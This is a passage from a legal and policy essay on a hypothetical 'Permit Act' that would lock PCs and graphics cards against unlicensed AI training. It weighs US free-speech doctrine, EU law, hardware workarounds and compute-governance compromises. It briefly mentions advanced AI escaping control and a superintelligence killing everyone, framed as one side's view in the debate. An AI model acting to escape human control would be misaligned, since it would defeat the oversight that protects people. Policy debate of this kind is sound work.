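Most of the Permit Act would probably survive under any of these rulings. A person who trains a model is giving instructions to a computer, and *Corley* leaves such instructions wholly unprotected. The owner could answer that people need tools to speak, and that in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. But that tax singled out the press, whereas the Permit Act's limit depends on the amount of computing, regardless of the model's output. A court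 that accepted her argument would therefore probably apply intermediate scrutiny, and preventing a catastrophe is clearly an important interest. The weakest part of the law would be its breadth, since it locks every new PC to catch a small number of large training runs.

The ban on tampering raises harder legal questions if it covers publishing as well as tampering itself. Someone who posted the source code of unapproved firmware could cite *Junger*, but prosecutors could cite *Corley*, in which the court upheld a very similar ban. An article in plain English about a flaw in the firmware would have much stronger protection. So would research papers on better training methods, which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would restrict. A US law that banned papers because of their subject would probably face strict scrutiny.

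Trained AI models are difficult to classify. They consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read as text, so a judge might treat them like object code. But researchers study and exchange them to learn how they work, which is the kind of use the Third Circuit told courts to look for.

### The Permit Act under EU law

Suppose France passes the Permit Act. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes its duties on gatekeepers, not on governments. It does bar member states from placing extra duties on gatekeepers to make markets fairer. But they can still regulate the same companies for other reasons, provided the rules comply with EU law and do not apply because a company is a gatekeeper. The Permit Act is about safety and covers every PC maker, so this ban would not block it.

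If France also ordered Microsoft to block unlicensed training programs on Windows, Microsoft might have to break Article 6(4) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires gatekeepers such as Microsoft to let people install and use other companies' software. EU regulations normally override conflicting national laws. France could point to Article 8(1), which requires gatekeepers to comply in a way that respects laws on cybersecurity and product safety. But Article 8(1) governs how gatekeepers carry out their duties and does not obviously cancel them.

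Under Article 10 of the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission may exempt a gatekeeper from a particular duty, wholly or in part, but only on grounds of public health or public security. It can act on its own initiative or at the gatekeeper's request, for which it has published a form (European Commission, 2023). It must decide within three months of a complete request, give reasons, and review the exemption at least once a year. In urgent cases it can suspend the duty before finishing its assessment.

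EU courts usually take public security to require a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and a credible risk of catastrophe from unlicensed AI would probably meet that test. But France could not grant the Article 10 exemption itself, and the exemption only excuses a company from a duty under the Digital Markets Act. It does not authorise any government to lock a device. The Act also would not protect the owner of a graphics card, because Nvidia is not a gatekeeper and the services the Act covers do not include firmware for components.

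The Repair Directive requires governments to write its rules into national law, but the duties in those rules fall on manufacturers, as the European Parliament's *Common rules promoting the repair of goods* explains. The Council of the EU's *Directive on common rules promoting the repair of goods* (2024) rests on the EU's power to harmonise national laws for its single market, so it was not meant to give citizens a right against the state. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)155* (2024), the duty to repair covers only products for which other EU laws already set repair requirements, and ordinary PCs do not seem to be among them.

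If the EU added PCs to the directive, makers could still defend the locked firmware. The directive lets them use software that impedes repair when "legitimate and objective factors" justify it, and obeying a safety law would almost certainly qualify. They usually would not need the exception, because a technician can replace a broken part and reinstall the approved firmware. The directive might help against a maker that used the Permit Act as an excuse to reject other companies' batteries.

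Other EU rules would be a bigger obstacle for France. A member state must notify the Commission of a draft technical rule for products and normally wait three months before adopting it, and national courts can refuse to apply a rule if the state didn't notify the Commission. PC makers could also argue that the French law restricts the free movement of goods or conflicts with the EU's common rules on AI models. France would reply that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

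None of these objections would work if the EU itself passed the Permit Act, because a new regulation could override the Digital Markets Act and the Repair Directive. Opponents would have to rely on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects free expression, property and the freedom to run a business. Judges would ask whether the law was proportionate. As in the United States, the hardest part to justify would be locking all PCs to control a few of them.

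### Campaigners, skills and existing machines

Laws that cannot override the Permit Act could still make it harder to pass and enforce. Years of disputes over phones, repairs and routers have produced organised groups with lawyers, engineers and mailing lists. These groups have won changes before, including the 2014 law that restored phone unlocking and California's exemption for free operating systems.

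Campaigners might find it harder to recruit the public against the Permit Act. Phone locks affected anyone who wanted to change networks. Under the Permit Act, a new PC would still run Windows or Linux, games and a web browser, so most buyers would never notice the limit. The most likely allies are universities and small companies that train models, because they would have to apply for permits.

Technical skill has sometimes mattered more than the result in court. In the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code as a printed book because US export rules did not cover books. In *Corley*, the film studios won their case, but by then people had copied DeCSS around the world and printed it on T-shirts. These campaigns succeeded because small programs are easy to copy. People can't copy a graphics card so easily, but they could share a program that removes its limit.

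Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining is a useful precedent. In March 2021, weeks after the first limited card went on sale, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from that card. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash published software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. A government would put more effort into an AI limit and could prosecute people who broke it. But firmware can recognise mining fairly easily because it is a fixed calculation. AI training would be harder to recognise because it varies and resembles other scientific work.

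The Permit Act also leaves existing machines alone, and better algorithms could make them more useful over time. If training needs kept falling by two-thirds a year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the same job would need 1/27 of the computing after three years. An unlocked RTX 5090, at 0.4 H100-equivalents, could then do what takes about 11 H100s today:

0.4 × 27 ≈ 11.

The government could respond by lowering the permit limit, but the old cards would lack firmware to enforce it. Those cards would slowly wear out, and they would matter less for the most advanced models, which need thousands of chips.

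Manufacturers' current practices would mostly help the government. Nvidia's recent chips and most new PCs already check signatures on firmware or start-up software, so complying would take makers less work than it would have 20 years ago. PC makers could remove the option to turn off Secure Boot without redesigning anything. Some manufacturers might lock more than the law required because it was cheaper, as some router companies did.

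### A government that can repeal the measures

A government with enough votes to pass the Permit Act would probably have enough to repeal any measure that conflicted with it. Congress can amend section 1201 and override state laws, and EU legislators can amend the Digital Markets Act. Legislators cannot repeal the GNU General Public License, but it does not stop them from requiring locked devices. None of the measures now in force is a constitutional right, which an ordinary majority could not remove. New Hampshire's proposed right to compute would have been a state constitutional right, but federal law would still have overridden it.

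These measures can't guarantee protection against a restriction, because a government could repeal them, but they can delay one. A repeal needs a bill and a vote, and both give opponents a chance to explain what people would lose. In Colorado, a bill to narrow the repair law passed the Senate, then failed after drawing press attention. A public fight like this is useful as long as voters can remove officials who lose it and judges can overrule them.

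Legal rights give no protection against a government that elections and courts no longer constrain. Without repealing any law, it could order the companies that hold the signing keys to block a program, much as Russia forced Apple and Google to remove the Navalny voting app by threatening their staff. Its success would depend on how many people it had to coerce. A few threats would be enough if every new PC accepted firmware only from a handful of approved signers, but if PCs accepted their owners' keys, the government would have to find and coerce the owners.

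This is a practical reason not to build the locks in quieter times. The security expert Bruce Schneier has long warned that it is poor civic hygiene to install technologies that a police state could use. But unlocked computers would offer only limited protection against a dictatorship, which would also control the police and the electricity supply and could imprison people for owning one. It would probably control the largest data centres as well. Home computers could help its opponents communicate privately and run AI models that the government had not altered, but they could not match those data centres in training new models.

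### The argument over whether resistance should succeed

Supporters of widely held computing power see it as a check on rulers and monopolists. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI development would probably fail or backfire, because people with full access to a powerful model would gain a large advantage over everyone else. He preferred to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development open.

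Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) from the less dramatic view that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. They argue that restricting access would concentrate AI in a few companies and create single points of failure, and that societies should instead strengthen their defences against misuse.

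The case for allowing such a restriction does not depend on trusting governments. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. He argued that a few people among billions would use one, so a civilisation that discovered such a technology could survive only with extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He did not claim that anyone had discovered one yet, and he acknowledged that the necessary surveillance could help a tyranny.

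Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would kill everyone, whatever its builders intended. In their view, giving more people the ability to build one would not keep anyone in check, since a single careless developer could cause this outcome.

The claim about checking power is strongest for running and adapting models, because a journalist who runs a model on her own PC does not depend on a company that the government can pressure. The claim is weaker for training the most advanced models, since an owner's freedom to train small ones does little to challenge companies with thousands of chips. But the Permit Act's signed firmware would let the government restrict what people run as well, by approving a different version.

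Bostrom's argument justifies controls on home computers only if someone could cause a catastrophe with one. If training a dangerous model requires a large data centre, inspectors can check data centres instead of homes. If people could download that model and misuse it at home, limiting its release would be the better remedy, because running a model takes much less computing than training it.

### Proposals meant to satisfy both sides

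One compromise is to control only large collections of chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues favour using computing power to regulate AI but recommend exempting small-scale and non-AI computing. They warn that badly designed controls could harm privacy and concentrate power.

Yonadav Shavit described a possible way to enforce such a restriction in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Firmware on data-centre chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in memory. The developer would keep records of the training, and an inspector could later check whether the recorded training would have produced the snapshots. The design is meant to keep the developer's data and methods confidential, and it requires nothing of consumer devices. It would fail if people could train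 dangerous models on untracked chips.

Another compromise is "owner override", which Seth Schoen, then at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, proposed in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003). An owner sitting at the computer could make it report any software she chose, even if it was running something else. Malware could not do this remotely, so attestation would still protect her from attackers, but no company or official could use it against her. This would suit home PCs well. It could not enforce a limit on AI training, because an owner who broke the limit could use the override to conceal it.

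In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed an off switch for AI chips that would limit the power of whoever controls it. He suggested that governments might need to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones, would stop unless they received new signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Each signature would work for every chip, which would prevent the most obvious abuse, shutting down one company or critic while sparing the rest. Stolen keys, which Reber warned about, would still be a risk, and an all-or-nothing switch would be of little use against a single offender.

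A permit system could also adopt the safeguards from *Bernstein*, even though the Constitution probably does not require them for training. Officials would have to decide by a fixed date, and an applicant could go quickly to court, where the government would have to prove the danger. This would restrain officials who wanted to favour one company or punish a critic. The safeguards would not work under a government that ignored its judges, but Buterin's foreign signatories could still refuse to cooperate.

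### Facts in dispute

The two sides share more values than their rhetoric suggests, since both fear that a small group could gain unchecked power. They disagree mostly about what is likely to happen:

| Question | Answer that favours open computers | Answer that favours wider control |
|---|---|---|
| Can people keep advanced AI under control? | Yes, with ordinary engineering and gradual experience | Nobody knows how, so any developer could cause a disaster |
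| How much computing does a dangerous model need? | Thousands of chips for the foreseeable future | Less each year, and eventually a few home cards |
| Does wide access help defenders or attackers more? | Defenders, because more people can find and fix weaknesses | Attackers, because one success may be irreversible |
| Would officials keep a control to its original purpose? | No, they would extend it once the locks existed | Yes, if the law set narrow limits and others could check them |

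The amount of computing is the easiest of these to measure. If researchers can reproduce last year's leading models with much less hardware, limits on data centres alone will become less effective. But that would not prove that the next dangerous model will need little hardware to train for the first time. Governments could track the hardware needed for both before deciding whether to lock any home computers.

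Experience with other locks gives mixed evidence about whether officials keep restrictions narrow. The Federal Communications Commission narrowed its demands on router makers after engineers complained, while New York extended its rule on 3D printers to industrial cutting machines. Whether advanced AI would escape control is much harder to test safely, because a conclusive experiment could itself be a disaster. People who think escape is likely want restrictions before there is proof. Their opponents answer that a government could use the same reasoning to justify almost any power over people's computers.
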